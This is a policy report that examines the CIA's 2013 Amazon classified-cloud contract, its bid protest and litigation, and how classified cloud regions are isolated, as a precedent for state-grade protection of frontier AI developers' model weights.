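# US Intelligence Cloud Contracts as a Precedent for State-Secured AI Computing

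## What would it mean to protect AI computing as the state protects its secrets?

A classified cloud is a group of data centers that a commercial company builds and runs for a government's secret work. The US intelligence community, now 18 agencies, has had one for more than a decade. The CIA hired Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, to build it in 2013. Other suppliers have joined since, and AI models now run inside some of these data centers. Officials and researchers have started asking for what sounds like much the same protection for the companies that make AI models, so that foreign intelligence services cannot steal the models. The cloud contracts are an obvious precedent, but whether they are a good one depends partly on what there is to steal from those companies.

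### What a foreign state would want

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known American ones. To train a model, a very large number of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers inside it until it does its tasks well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in files, and anybody who copies the files and has enough chips can run the model. Frontier developers mostly keep their best weights closed. Customers send questions over the internet and receive answers without getting the files.

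According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than models whose weights anyone may download, which makes them attractive targets for everyone from amateur hackers to states. Someone who steals the weights avoids both the development cost and the developer's safeguards, because a developer can refuse a request or cut off a customer only on servers it controls.

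The case for protection is also strategic. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for AI developers on behalf of the non-profit SL5 Task Force. They mainly have in mind a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. By then, they argue, much of a model's value comes from the research it does inside the company, more than from sales. A rival state would have good reason to acquire such a model or, failing that, to stop anyone else from having it. The requirements therefore address sabotage as well as theft, and cover the research and software that would let someone build a comparable model as well as the weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) similarly lists the weights, proprietary algorithms and training data held together at a frontier training site.

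Lohn (2026) told a US government commission in April that the Chinese Communist Party seems to view cyber operations as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, alongside buying compiled data from vendors and siphoning off data in transit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers have committed to securing their model weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Research indicates that AI data centers may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Some fixes, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years.

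Guarding a model's weights does not prevent copying by distillation, which involves asking the model a huge number of questions and training a second model to imitate its answers. The copier needs only a customer's access. In April 2026, the White House accused China of distilling American systems on an "industrial scale", as Government Executive reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

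### How the government guards a secret

Cloud computing means renting computers that somebody else owns and runs. A retailer that once would have bought a thousand servers for the December rush and left them idle for most of the year can now rent them and return them in January. AWS pitches its cloud to government the same way, promising low variable costs instead of capital spending and hundreds or thousands of servers within minutes.

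Cloud companies group their data centers into regions, such as Amazon's in northern Virginia. A commercial region serves ordinary customers over the internet. Many of them share the same buildings and machines, each in a walled-off portion called a tenancy. Cloud company staff also run classified regions, but these are closed to the public internet and used only for work at a given level of secrecy.

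The relevant classification levels are Secret and Top Secret. Officials mark information Secret if they expect its disclosure to cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. A military unit's deployment plan might be Secret, and an agency's method of listening to a foreign leader's calls might be Top Secret.

Some intelligence has even tighter rules, and people may handle it only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that meets a government construction code. The code, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, covers walls, alarms, entrances, soundproofing and shielding against stray signals that could reveal what a computer is doing. Analysts leave their phones in lockers outside.

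An air-gapped system has no ordinary network connection to the outside. An engineer working inside one cannot simply download a software update; the update has to arrive by controlled transfer, for instance on a disk that security staff have inspected. The system can still span several sites, because the air gap separates the closed network as a whole from other networks. AWS sells dedicated lines from a customer's own network into its Secret region, and the air-gapped network that Thiergart and colleagues propose for AI developers could join several sites, including a remote office in San Francisco, over encrypted links.

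The government must approve people as well as buildings. A personnel clearance is its decision, after investigating someone's past, finances and foreign contacts, that the person may have access to secrets up to a certain level. A technician needs one to replace failed disks in a Top Secret data center, but not to do the same job for a shopping site.

Finally, a system needs accreditation, a government official's formal decision that it may handle information of a given classification. The AWS Secret region, for example, is approved to store and process data up to Secret under both a Defense Department guide, at the guide's Impact Level 6, and the intelligence community's ICD 503. A data center with the same locks and software but no official's signature could not properly hold a Secret file. Accreditation therefore depends on a government official who has the authority and is willing to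 accept the remaining risk.

### Who has asked for this

The calls for state-grade protection of AI data centers differ in whose secrets they are about, and it is easy to read past this.

Later work repeatedly cites a section of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) headed "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". The plan argues that because AI is already suited to processing raw intelligence and will probably work on some of the government's most sensitive data, the data centers where these models run "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". It recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and the standards agency NIST work with industry to create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and that agencies make more use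 of classified computing for AI.

The demanding sentence about the most capable attackers therefore applies to the government's data. The White House addressed developers' own secrets in a separate, much milder passage, which says several departments and intelligence agencies should "collaborate with leading American AI developers" to help them guard against hackers and insiders. That passage sets no standard for buildings and does not require developers to be able to withstand any particular attacker.

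The main newer document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), keeps the same split. President Trump signed it on June 5, 2026, giving officials 90 days to write a roadmap for the government's access to advanced computing. The roadmap should include commissioning AI computing facilities with high security requirements, if Congress provides the money. These facilities would again be for the national security agencies. The deadline passed in early September, and the White House does not appear to have published a roadmap.

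The memorandum's provisions for companies go further than the Action Plan did. It gave officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which testers play the attacker, assistance with vetting staff, better physical and cyber security for data centers, and technical support like that given to defense contractors. Companies cannot easily get this kind of help on their own, but they can decline to take part.

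Congress has also moved in both directions. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, part of the annual defense act, requires AI systems the Pentagon buys to be secured in proportion to the harm that would result if someone stole or tampered with them. This requirement reaches developers through their sales to the military. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025, addresses theft more directly. It requires the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and secures the government's own, to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by states, but developers have no duty to follow it.

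Technical standards have been slow to arrive. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a first public draft for NIST, was published in late July 2026, a year after the Action Plan, with comments open until September 25. It compares AI data centers with older supercomputing centers to see where existing security advice falls short. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, treats the draft as carrying out the Action Plan's call for standards and describes its recommendations as basic. The draft covers infrastructure for training AI models as well as for running them, and it applies to developers' own sites, although the Action Plan's call was for secure sites for the military and the spy agencies.

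Outside government, the emphasis is instead on protecting the companies' secrets. In March 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) advised Washington to work with the private sector on stricter security requirements for AI labs and data centers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that developers may in time need advice and support from their own state's intelligence and security agencies to hold off another state. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what mattered most for AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance, and public-private partnerships on security ranked sixth. The paper supports these partnerships because labs face threats from states that no single company can handle.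 Some of the researchers work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI labs and would gain from several of the recommendations. They disclose this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers at RAND, the research organization behind part of the work, checked for it, but the ranking is still best read as the view of a small group with a stake in the results.

The most recent and bluntest call comes from Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), whose *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on November 30, argues that Washington must treat the labs' security as a "national security responsibility, not a private business decision". Under the June memorandum, which relies on willing partners, security remains a business decision, though the government offers help.

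### Two arrangements that sound alike

A classified cloud holds the government's secrets on a company's machines. State-secured AI computing would hold a company's secrets under government-grade protection.

In the first arrangement, the government owns the secrets, buys the service, writes the security rules, clears the staff and signs the accreditation. If the operator falls short, the government can refuse to put its data there. In the second, these roles are split. The developer owns the secrets and may rent its data centers from another company, and it is unclear who would set the rules or who could refuse to use an operator that fell short.

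The draft by Thiergart and colleagues adapts much of the SCIF code to help developers reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels of protection for model weights, with the company filling the government's roles itself. It substitutes the developer's models and secrets for classified information, the top tier of a private vetting scheme for a government clearance, and the company's own chief security officer or site security manager for the accrediting authority. Thiergart and colleagues call the vetting the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but acknowledge that it may be too weak. They leave open whether developers will need classified contracts, shared government information or new law to do better.

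"Government-grade" protection can therefore mean protection by the government, or by a company that copies the government's methods. Feldman and colleagues want something closer to the first, while the SL5 draft is an attempt to get as far as possible with the second. The cloud contracts are evidence only about the first, because the government always kept its own role in protecting the systems.

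People who cite the contracts as a precedent could be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

1. A commercial operator can build and run infrastructure that meets the government's standards for secret work. The evidence would be what the operators delivered, at what cost and how reliably, and whether anybody without a stake in the contracts has checked. Accreditation is some evidence for this, but it records a judgment that the risk was acceptable. It is not a record of attacks that failed.

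2. The operator can keep that infrastructure apart from its ordinary business. This could fail even if the first claim holds. An operator might run an excellent classified region and still let an intruder in through software, staff or suppliers that it shares with its commercial regions. The evidence here is about what crosses the boundary, in which direction, and who inspects it.

3. The arrangement would carry over to a frontier developer's own weights and training. Both of the other claims could be true and this one false. An intelligence agency does not need to let the public use its secrets, so the operator can shut them away from its other customers. A frontier developer makes its living by selling access to the thing it wants to protect, and its researchers need to work on that thing every day. It would also have to fit the training of new models behind the boundary, which is a different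 job from storing intelligence files or running a model that somebody has already trained.

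## What did the CIA buy from Amazon in 2013?

In February 2013 the CIA hired AWS under a contract called Commercial Cloud Services (C2S) to build a copy of its public cloud on government property and run it for all 17 agencies then in the intelligence community. The CIA does not normally disclose its contracts, and it declined to comment when the deal leaked that March in *Sources* (2013), a report in the government technology trade magazine FCW. The terms became public largely because IBM lost the competition and protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and also hears complaints from losing bidders. Amazon then took the dispute to a federal court. GAO and the court both published redacted accounts of how the CIA had chosen.

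### Build or buy

The plan for a shared cloud grew out of budget cuts. In October 2011 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, announced cuts of more than $10 billion. Up to half of the savings was to come from information technology, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Clapper said cloud computing would make much of that saving possible, though it was not a "panacea", according to Breaking Defense's *U.S. Intelligence Budget Faces Double Digit Cuts* (2011). Within days officials announced that the agencies would share computing services instead of each building its own. In Federal News Network's *Intel CIOs finding common ground in shared services*, Al Tarasiuk, the intelligence community's chief information officer, explained that agencies would no longer have the money to run their technology as before.

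Government Executive's *Daring Deal*, published in the summer of 2014, describes a sometimes contentious debate among the intelligence community's leaders in 2011 over whether to build a shared cloud themselves or buy one. A former intelligence official familiar with the deal told the magazine that money was a factor but not the main one. The agencies' spending on technology reached $8 billion in 2013, and the magazine thought they could have put billions into their own cloud without much objection from Congress. The official said the deciding factors were how soon analysts could use the new system and whether it would keep up with commercial technology afterwards. "Anybody can build a data center," the official said. AWS made more than 200 improvements to its public cloud in 2013, and the CIA wanted the option of adopting each new one as it appeared.

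This is one unnamed person's recollection. It is compatible with the talk of severe cuts, despite a slight tension between the two, because the cuts explain why the agencies had to share a cloud but not why an outside company should own it.

Douglas Wolfe, who became the CIA's chief information officer in October 2013, gave much the same reasons in public. He said in Nextgov's *CIA CIO Opens Up About Amazon Cloud* (2014) that the people behind the purchase had been asking "How do we keep up?" Wolfe expected a new computing environment to take days to set up instead of months or years. He also liked paying by usage because, he told an audience, government buyers "always order for the peak need" (Corbin, 2014, *CIA Off and Running With Amazon Web Services*). Wolfe faced many skeptics, particularly about security, and admitted in Route Fifty's *Wolfe brings the cloud to the intelligence community*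 (2014) that he too had once preferred equipment he could own and kick.

Intelligence agencies expected to use both the CIA's Amazon cloud and a separate cloud that the NSA built itself and opened in 2013. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, planned to host applications on the CIA's cloud and do its analysis on the NSA's, according to FedTech's *The CIA Prepares to Launch Cloud Services* (2014). The CIA hired only Amazon for the commercial half of the arrangement, although Gus Hunt, the CIA technology chief who led the C2S deal, said in Route Fifty's *CIA, NSA see benefits in double-barreled approach to the cloud* (2013) that a sole provider tends not to act in the customer's best interest.

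### A copy of the public cloud

The CIA asked for a copy of the supplier's existing public cloud, modified where necessary, which the supplier would install on government premises and operate, according to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013). Judge Thomas Wheeler (2013), in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, called it a "custom clone". Before the CIA would score a proposal, the bidder had to show that it was already an established cloud company with a large public service. Microsoft and AT&T protested against details of this requirement in the summer of 2012, and the CIA removed the wording they had challenged.

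AWS would supply the cloud in two forms. With infrastructure as a service, AWS managed the network, the storage, the servers and the software that divides one physical server into several virtual ones, while the agency managed everything above that, from the operating system to the data. With platform as a service, AWS also managed the operating system and supporting software, leaving the agency to manage only its applications and data. In both cases, Amazon's engineers were responsible for the machines that held the agencies' secrets. The CIA's *IC C2E Market Survey* (2019) describes the contract as covering material up to Top Secret, including intelligence restricted to secure facilities known as SCIFs.

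AWS also owned the hardware and maintained it as it did in its public data centers. According to AIwire's *Spy Agency Adding Capabilities to its AWS Cloud*, Wolfe said in February 2015 that the CIA had provided only concrete pads and electric power, and that AWS had delivered the rest. An earlier newspaper report, *Amazon shifted strategy in pursuit of CIA contract* (Greene, 2013), describes the data center itself as the agency's property, so it is not clear who owned the building. Because Amazon's computers sat on government land, the CIA controlled who entered the site without having to buy or replace any servers.

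The agencies rented this cloud and paid for what they used. It ran on the intelligence community's own network. In *CTOvision Interviews CIA CIO Doug Wolfe on Commercial Cloud Services (C2S)*, Wolfe described it to Gourley as "essentially a private AWS availability zone". An availability zone is Amazon's term for a data center, or a cluster of them, that can keep running when others fail. New services that AWS introduced in its public zones would reach the agencies shortly afterwards. Outside developers could build and test software on the public version and then expect it to run on the secret one.

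Amazon had to change its approach to win the contract. Greene reported that the CIA would be the first AWS customer to have the servers on its own premises, and that the company had until then promoted the public cloud with "near-religious zeal". Lydia Leong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, read the deal as a sign that Amazon would build private clouds for customers ready to spend $600 million, and perhaps less. Amazon also stood to gain in reputation. Competitors still dismissed AWS as the technology of an online bookseller, but if the CIA trusted it with secrets, a bank or a hospital could hardly call it unsafe. That helps explain why Amazon would take on the cost of fitting out data centers for a customer that had promised to buy rather little.

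### What the contract committed each side to

C2S was a fixed-price contract that set terms but left the quantity open, and agencies bought services through task orders over time. Under the first task order, the CIA paid AWS a fixed sum to manage the project up to initial operating capability, the point at which agencies could start using the cloud. AWS had 270 days to reach it. The next task order covered the first year of cloud services and guaranteed AWS a minimum payment, so that it could recover some of its construction spending even if few agencies used the cloud. Agencies bought everything else from a catalog of services with fixed prices.

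The sources disagree about how long the contract ran. GAO gives a base period of four years, with optional extensions of three years and two. Wheeler gives five years and the same extensions, for a total of ten years. The difference may come from the 270 days that GAO lists separately from the base period, which bring it to about four years and nine months. GAO also refers elsewhere to IBM's price advantage "over 5 years".

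The sources disagree more about the money. GAO gives $600 million as the maximum for the base period alone. FCW's first report spread the same sum over ten years, and Government Executive was still using that version in the summer of 2014. GAO's version works out to a maximum of $120 million to $150 million a year, depending on the length of the base period, compared with $60 million in FCW's. GAO's version deserves more weight because its lawyers worked from the CIA's own request for proposals, while FCW relied on unnamed sources. Wheeler, who had the full 13,048-page record, does not mention a ceiling.

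On either reading, $600 million was the most the agencies could order, and they were free to order far less. Apart from the set-up price, Amazon was guaranteed only $25 million.

### Why the CIA chose the more expensive bid

Five companies submitted proposals in July 2012. By autumn, AWS, IBM and a third bidder that neither GAO nor the court named were still competing. The CIA's final comparison was between AWS and IBM, and Wheeler reproduces the scores.

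| | AWS | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | Low | High |
| Evaluated price | $148.06 million | $93.9 million |
| Price in the company's own bid | $149.06 million | $64.8 million |
| Guaranteed minimum | $25 million | $39 million |
| Demonstration of the technology | Very good | Marginal |
| Written technical proposal | Exceptional | Very good |
| Promised service levels | Very good | Satisfactory |
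| Management | Satisfactory | Very good |
| Confidence from past work | High | Moderate |
| Security | Pass | Pass |

The CIA used the evaluated price to compare bids, and it is not the value of the contract. The CIA calculated it by adding each company's set-up price to the cost of six sample workloads at that company's catalog prices, then correcting for cases where a bidder had not followed the instructions. AWS's evaluated price was $54 million (58 percent) higher over the base period.

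Under the CIA's rules, price carried slightly less weight than all the other factors combined. The official who chose Amazon judged that its technical advantages were "well worth the price premium" and would make it easier for agencies to start using the cloud. Ease of adoption mattered because all the savings depended on agencies giving up their own systems, and agencies would pay only if they used the cloud.

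IBM's largest technical problem was auto-scaling, in which a cloud adds computers to an application when demand rises and removes them when it falls. Without it, an agency has to guess how much capacity a crisis will need and reserve it in advance. IBM had demonstrated auto-scaling, but some wording in its final written proposal suggested that its existing public cloud could do this only for applications from IBM's own catalog, and the agencies would be bringing their own. IBM promised that the new cloud would scale every application, but did not explain in enough detail how it would add this ability. GAO thought that IBM might well have already had the capability, but still found the CIA's low mark reasonable because IBM had never clearly said so.

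The CIA also doubted that IBM's bid was as cheap as it looked. IBM's guaranteed minimum was more than double what the CIA expected to buy from it in the first year, so the agency would probably have owed a lot for services it had not used. The proposed terms would also have let IBM ask to restructure the whole deal if later orders fell short of the minimum. The deciding official recorded these points but said they were not the basis for choosing Amazon.

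Amazon's management approach scored lower than IBM's, and the press had reported five outages in Amazon's public cloud between April and December 2012, while the CIA was considering the bids. The evaluators knew of the reports but did not mark Amazon down, because none of them showed whether Amazon had broken its service commitments to the affected customers. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one of Amazon's references, told the CIA that it ran critical services on AWS and had lost no time to the outages. IBM also complained about the decision not to mark Amazon down, and GAO sided with the CIA.

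Security played little part in the choice between Amazon and IBM, because the CIA scored it as pass or fail and both companies passed. The extra $54 million bought better scaling, better service terms and less risk of a failed project. The CIA did not try to measure whether Amazon's cloud would be harder to break into than IBM's. The government had set the security standard in advance, and the winner would have to prove later, during accreditation, that it met the standard. The competition therefore shows that at least two commercial companies could satisfy the CIA in their proposals, but it is little evidence of how well either would have resisted an attack.

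### Two complaints that nearly undid the award

IBM protested on February 26, 2013, twelve days after the CIA and Amazon signed the contract. On June 6, GAO rejected several of IBM's arguments but upheld two, one about the price of a sample workload and one about computer viruses.

The workload was Scenario 5 of the six. Bidders had to price clusters of thousands of ordinary servers that would split up 100 terabytes of data and process the pieces in parallel. The CIA told them to assume a "100% duty cycle", meaning the servers would never sit idle, but did not say how many times they would process the 100 terabytes.

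IBM asked about this before bidding, but the reply did little more than repeat the instruction. IBM then priced a full year of continuous processing, as the other bidders did. In its final proposal, in December 2012, it instead priced a single 36-hour run for each order, which cut the price drastically. The CIA's evaluators treated this as a mistake and scaled the price back up. A year has 8,760 hours, enough for 243 runs of 36 hours, so they priced each IBM order at 243 runs. The result was close to IBM's original price.

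GAO held that IBM had waited too long to object to the CIA's reading of the instruction, because IBM had known from the start that the wording was ambiguous. But it found the comparison unsound because the CIA had given both companies the same number of hours without knowing how much work each would do in them. Amazon had priced a year of continuous processing without stating how long one run would take on its machines, so the CIA did not know how many runs the price included. If a run took 18 hours, for example, Amazon's price would have covered 486 runs a year, twice as many as IBM's. If it took 72 hours, Amazon's price would have covered half as many runs as IBM's.

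Wheeler disagreed. The CIA's experts had testified that they left speed out deliberately, because it depended on each company's design and they wanted bidders to propose their own best commercial practice. Wheeler thought the CIA was entitled to compare the two systems by time. He also concluded that IBM had changed its price as a ploy, so that it would look very cheap if the CIA accepted the low figure and have something to protest about if the CIA corrected it. IBM strongly denied this.

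Wheeler's answer is stronger on the law than on the facts, because he did not establish that the two evaluated prices covered equal amounts of processing. The $54 million premium is therefore a rough figure. This uncertainty probably did not affect the outcome. Even at the companies' own proposed prices, which made IBM $84 million cheaper, IBM would have had the weaker technical bid and the high risk rating.

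The complaint about viruses has more to do with security. The CIA's standard clause required the contractor to certify that it would undertake to ensure that any software it provided was free of viruses, including ones that could expose data to unauthorized people. After choosing Amazon, but before signing, the CIA agreed to narrow the clause to software that Amazon had developed and provided itself. The certification therefore no longer covered the large amount of other companies' software that Amazon's proposal relied on, including security tools, the MySQL database and the Red Hat Enterprise Linux operating system.

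GAO objected because the other bidders had no chance to compete on the easier terms. Its hearing also showed that agency staff had believed Amazon was still certifying everything, and the contracting officer testified that the agency would have refused the change if it had looked more closely. The CIA argued afterwards that the change was unimportant because the cloud still had to pass an assessment under ICD 503, the intelligence community's accreditation rules, which include protection against malicious code. Amazon's detailed plan for meeting those rules was part of the contract. By the CIA's account, the narrower clause removed only the certificate and Amazon's duty to tell the contracting officer immediately about malicious code. GAO did not see why losing that duty was immaterial.

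Wheeler accepted that the clause was redundant and pointed out that IBM had also tried to disclaim responsibility for outside suppliers' software. This defeats IBM's claim that it was treated unfairly. It is less reassuring about security, because it means neither finalist wanted to vouch for every component of a cloud meant for Top Secret work. If a foreign intelligence service had tampered with a component before it reached Amazon, the government would have depended on the accreditation rules and Amazon's security plan to catch it.

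### How the court restored the contract

GAO recommended that the CIA reopen the competition, take revised bids and choose again. GAO's recommendations do not bind agencies, but the CIA decided to follow this one and also change other parts of its request. Amazon sued the government in the US Court of Federal Claims on July 24, before final revisions were due on August 16. Greene (2013) reported in *Amazon.com lawsuit criticizes handling of CIA contract* that Amazon complained IBM could now use its knowledge of Amazon's price and ratings to improve an uncompetitive offer.

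Wheeler ruled for Amazon on October 7, a few hours after hearing the arguments, and published his full reasons a month later. A losing bidder that identifies a mistake in the process must also show that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without it, and Wheeler found that GAO had not properly considered this. In his view, IBM lost because its proposal was inferior, and the contest was "not even close". He also thought a full new competition was out of proportion to two narrow faults and would force Amazon to bid against its own winning offer. He concluded that GAO's recommendation was irrational and that the CIA's decision to follow it was therefore irrational too.

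IBM said it would appeal and asked the court to stop work in the meantime. The government replied that more delay would harm national security, and at the end of October IBM withdrew the request, according to FCW's *IBM steps back from CIA deal* (2013).

### Did Amazon deliver in 270 days?

Amazon should have had the cloud ready for its first users by November 11, 2013, counting from the signing on February 14. It came online around the start of August 2014, almost nine months late. Nextgov's *CIA’s Amazon-Built Cloud Goes Live* (2014) attributes this date to a single unnamed source. Neither the CIA nor Amazon would confirm it, but it fits the CIA's public promise of a summer opening. Fortune's *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (2015) also puts the start in August.

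IBM caused much of that delay, because its protest automatically stopped work. The CIA overrode the stop on March 15, then agreed in the summer to hold the competition again. Nobody has said publicly how much Amazon built during those months. If the 270 days start with Wheeler's ruling, which freed both sides to proceed, the deadline becomes July 4, 2014, and Amazon missed it by about four weeks. This seems the fairer count, although it understates Amazon's delay if much of the work was already done by October.

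In June 2014, shortly before the service opened, the CIA was still testing Amazon's system against the agency's own security standards, a process that Wolfe called an "interesting sort of clash of cultures". All the intelligence agencies could take part in the accreditation, and Nextgov took the service's opening to mean that the entire community had vouched for it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images, was the first to put an application on the service.

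At that point the cloud had little beyond its basic infrastructure, and agencies still had to decide which applications and data to move. On February 25, 2015, two years after the signing, Wolfe announced that the cloud had reached "final operational capability" and said that AWS had been up and running in less than 18 months. He does not seem to have said which period he meant. About seventeen and a half months passed between the signing and the opening, and about sixteen and a half between the court's ruling and his announcement, so the claim is true of either period.

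The CIA evidently still considered the original target realistic in 2019. When it surveyed the market for a successor contract that year, it again allowed 270 days for a Top Secret service to start and wanted companies that already ran a large commercial cloud. AWS had been running its public cloud since 2006, so to meet the original target it had to reproduce a working system and get it accredited.

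## How is a classified cloud region kept apart from the commercial cloud it copies?

A classified region runs much the same software as the public cloud, but on separate machines in guarded buildings, with no internet connection and with staff who hold security clearances. Someone who steals the password to a company's ordinary Amazon account therefore cannot use it to reach the CIA's files. The separation is less complete for software and hardware, because the cloud company writes and updates much of the same software, and buys much of the same hardware, for both.

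The fullest public account of the government's requirements is a draft, the Intelligence Community's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Statement of Work (SOW)* (2020). It was prepared for Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), the CIA's multi-supplier successor to C2S. The final terms may differ, and suppliers may not have met every requirement. Most public information about the finished regions comes from the suppliers' own announcements, which are a reasonable guide to dates and basic design but not to how well the defenses work.

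### Which regions exist

The cloud that AWS opened for the agencies in 2014 is now called Top Secret-East. In *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*, AWS describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. The Secret region followed in 2017 and was also open to government customers outside the intelligence community, according to AWSInsider's *aws secret region for gov spooks* (2017). Washington Technology's *Microsoft touts top secret cloud as 'generally available'* (2021) reports that Microsoft's Top Secret regions were authorized and became generally available in August 2021.

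| Date | Company | Region or service | Level | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | AWS | Top Secret-East | Top Secret | Opened |
| November 20, 2017 | AWS | Secret Region, now Secret-East | Secret | Opened |
| August 16, 2021 | Microsoft | Azure Government Top Secret | Top Secret | Opened to customers |
| 2021 | AWS | Top Secret-West | Top Secret | Opened |
| February 2022 | Oracle | National Security Regions | Top Secret | Defense Department accreditation |
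| August 15, 2023 | Oracle | National Security Regions | Top Secret | Intelligence community authorization |
| April 2024 | Google | Google Distributed Cloud Hosted | Secret and Top Secret | Authorization |
| May 28, 2025 | Google | Google Distributed Cloud | Secret | Defense Department authorization |
| October 22, 2025 | AWS | Secret-West | Secret | Opened |

Microsoft also had a Secret cloud, which offered 73 services when its Top Secret cloud opened. The Oracle and Google dates are when the government approved each service, so customers may have started using it later. Google's product is less like a fixed region, because Google can install it in a customer's own data center.

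Accounts of Google's 2024 approval differ slightly. Nextgov's *Google is now authorized to host classified data in the cloud* (2024) describes a Defense Department authorization covering both Secret and Top Secret data. Palmer, the Google executive who announced the approval, describes it in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* as covering both levels for the intelligence agencies but only Top Secret for the Defense Department. Palmer's narrower version fits better with the separate Secret authorization that Palmer (2025) announced a year later.

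More classified clouds are on the way. In June 2026 NNSA, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, launched a cloud with AWS for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons information (NNSA 2026). In July CoreWeave, which rents chips to the biggest AI labs, said it would run its cloud inside SCIFs. The contractor Leidos will handle accreditation and secure architecture, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin 2026).

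### Buildings

ICD 705, the construction code for SCIFs, applies to the building, and ICD 503 applies to the computer system inside it. A supplier needs approval under both, because either physical access or badly configured software can expose classified data. Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* reports both approvals for its Top Secret regions, and ContentEngine's *US DoD Accredits Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI) for Top Secret Missions* (2022), a reposted Oracle press release, says Oracle's regions meet both standards.

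Under the Intelligence Community's draft, the company builds the facility, but it must submit construction plans showing how it will protect classified material and obtain SCIF accreditation from the government before the service opens. Only cleared and approved people may enter. The government can choose which access controls and intrusion alarms are installed, inspect administrative work on the spot, and set the deadline for reporting a break-in. Maintenance staff and materials may not carry company or government logos, presumably so that onlookers cannot tell what the building is for.

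These measures keep out burglars and unvetted visitors, but they do nothing about a server that somebody tampered with before delivery.

The government could have less control over the site under C2E than under C2S, when Amazon's machines stood on government land. The draft allows data centers on or off government premises, and its stated aim is to give suppliers little or no government property. On a company-owned site, the government's control comes from its power to withhold accreditation and its right to inspect.

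The draft also provides for several suppliers to share one government building, where they must be separated well enough to protect each company's equipment, designs and processes from the others. The government was therefore prepared to protect some commercial secrets on its own property, though only as a by-product of protecting government secrets.

The CIA planned to divide the work of approving computer systems under ICD 503 by naming one agency as the authorizing official for each supplier. An agency ordering services would still have to document its own security approval before anyone used them.

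### The network

The air gap stops an attacker on the internet from reaching the region directly. The region has no public login page to attack, and malicious software that got inside would have no ordinary way to send files out.

It does not cut the region off from every network, though. The draft defines an air-gapped network only as one not connected to the internet. Oracle (2023) says that its regions connect only to the government's classified networks, and Microsoft describes its own as natively connected to them. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021) reports that Microsoft uses separate network fiber for its classified clouds. AWS advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud but, on the same page, offers dedicated lines from customers' premises, so the isolation must be from the internet and the commercial cloud.

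The closed network can span long distances. The two AWS Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart, according to AWS, and customers can copy data between them. For most of that distance, the lines run outside the guarded buildings, and the data's secrecy depends on encryption.

Anyone who works on a connected classified network is already inside the air gap, so the gap does not stop a dishonest analyst, or an intruder who has taken over an analyst's computer, from misusing an account. Banasik and Byrd, who manage Google's air-gapped product, recall long-standing warnings that governments rely too much on single security controls (*Defending sovereign workloads*, 2024). Their product combines the gap with a "zero trust" design, which checks each request for access even when it comes from inside the network.

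The cloud provider runs the network within the region, while the government decides who may connect to it. Since June 2026, for example, defense contractors have been able to put their own classified work in AWS Secret-East. Amazon says a contractor first needs approval from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors' handling of secrets, and then sets up a private line from its existing secure site. According to AWS, companies using the Top Secret cloud also need a classified facility and a government-approved connection.

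### Accounts and partitions

Every cloud has an identity system that checks who is asking for something and whether they may have it. If the classified and commercial regions shared one, an attacker who took it over could give themselves access to both.

AWS keeps classified and commercial regions apart with partitions, which are groups of regions that each have an independent identity system. AWS's *Partitions* explains that every region belongs to exactly one partition and that a credential from one partition does not work in another. Features that normally link regions, such as automatic copying of stored files, work only within a partition. This protects against mistakes as well as theft. AWS offers no option to set up a nightly backup from one partition to another, so an administrator cannot do it by accident.

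On that page, AWS lists partitions for its commercial regions, its regions in China, and GovCloud, a set of regions for sensitive but unclassified government work. It lists none for the classified regions, but these almost certainly have their own partitions, because the air gap rules out the connection they would need to use a shared identity system.

The company builds and runs the identity system, but the agency decides what each analyst may see. Palmer says that in Google's version, Google authorizes access to the underlying infrastructure, and customers authorize access to the applications and data they put on it. If an agency gives too many of its own people access to a file, the partition will not stop them from opening it, because they all have valid accounts inside the partition.

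### Staff

A classified region needs cleared staff to run it, but a cloud company's ordinary workforce is international and has mostly never had a security investigation. AWS says that cleared US citizens support its Top Secret cloud around the clock. Oracle also uses cleared engineers, who work from secure operations centers.

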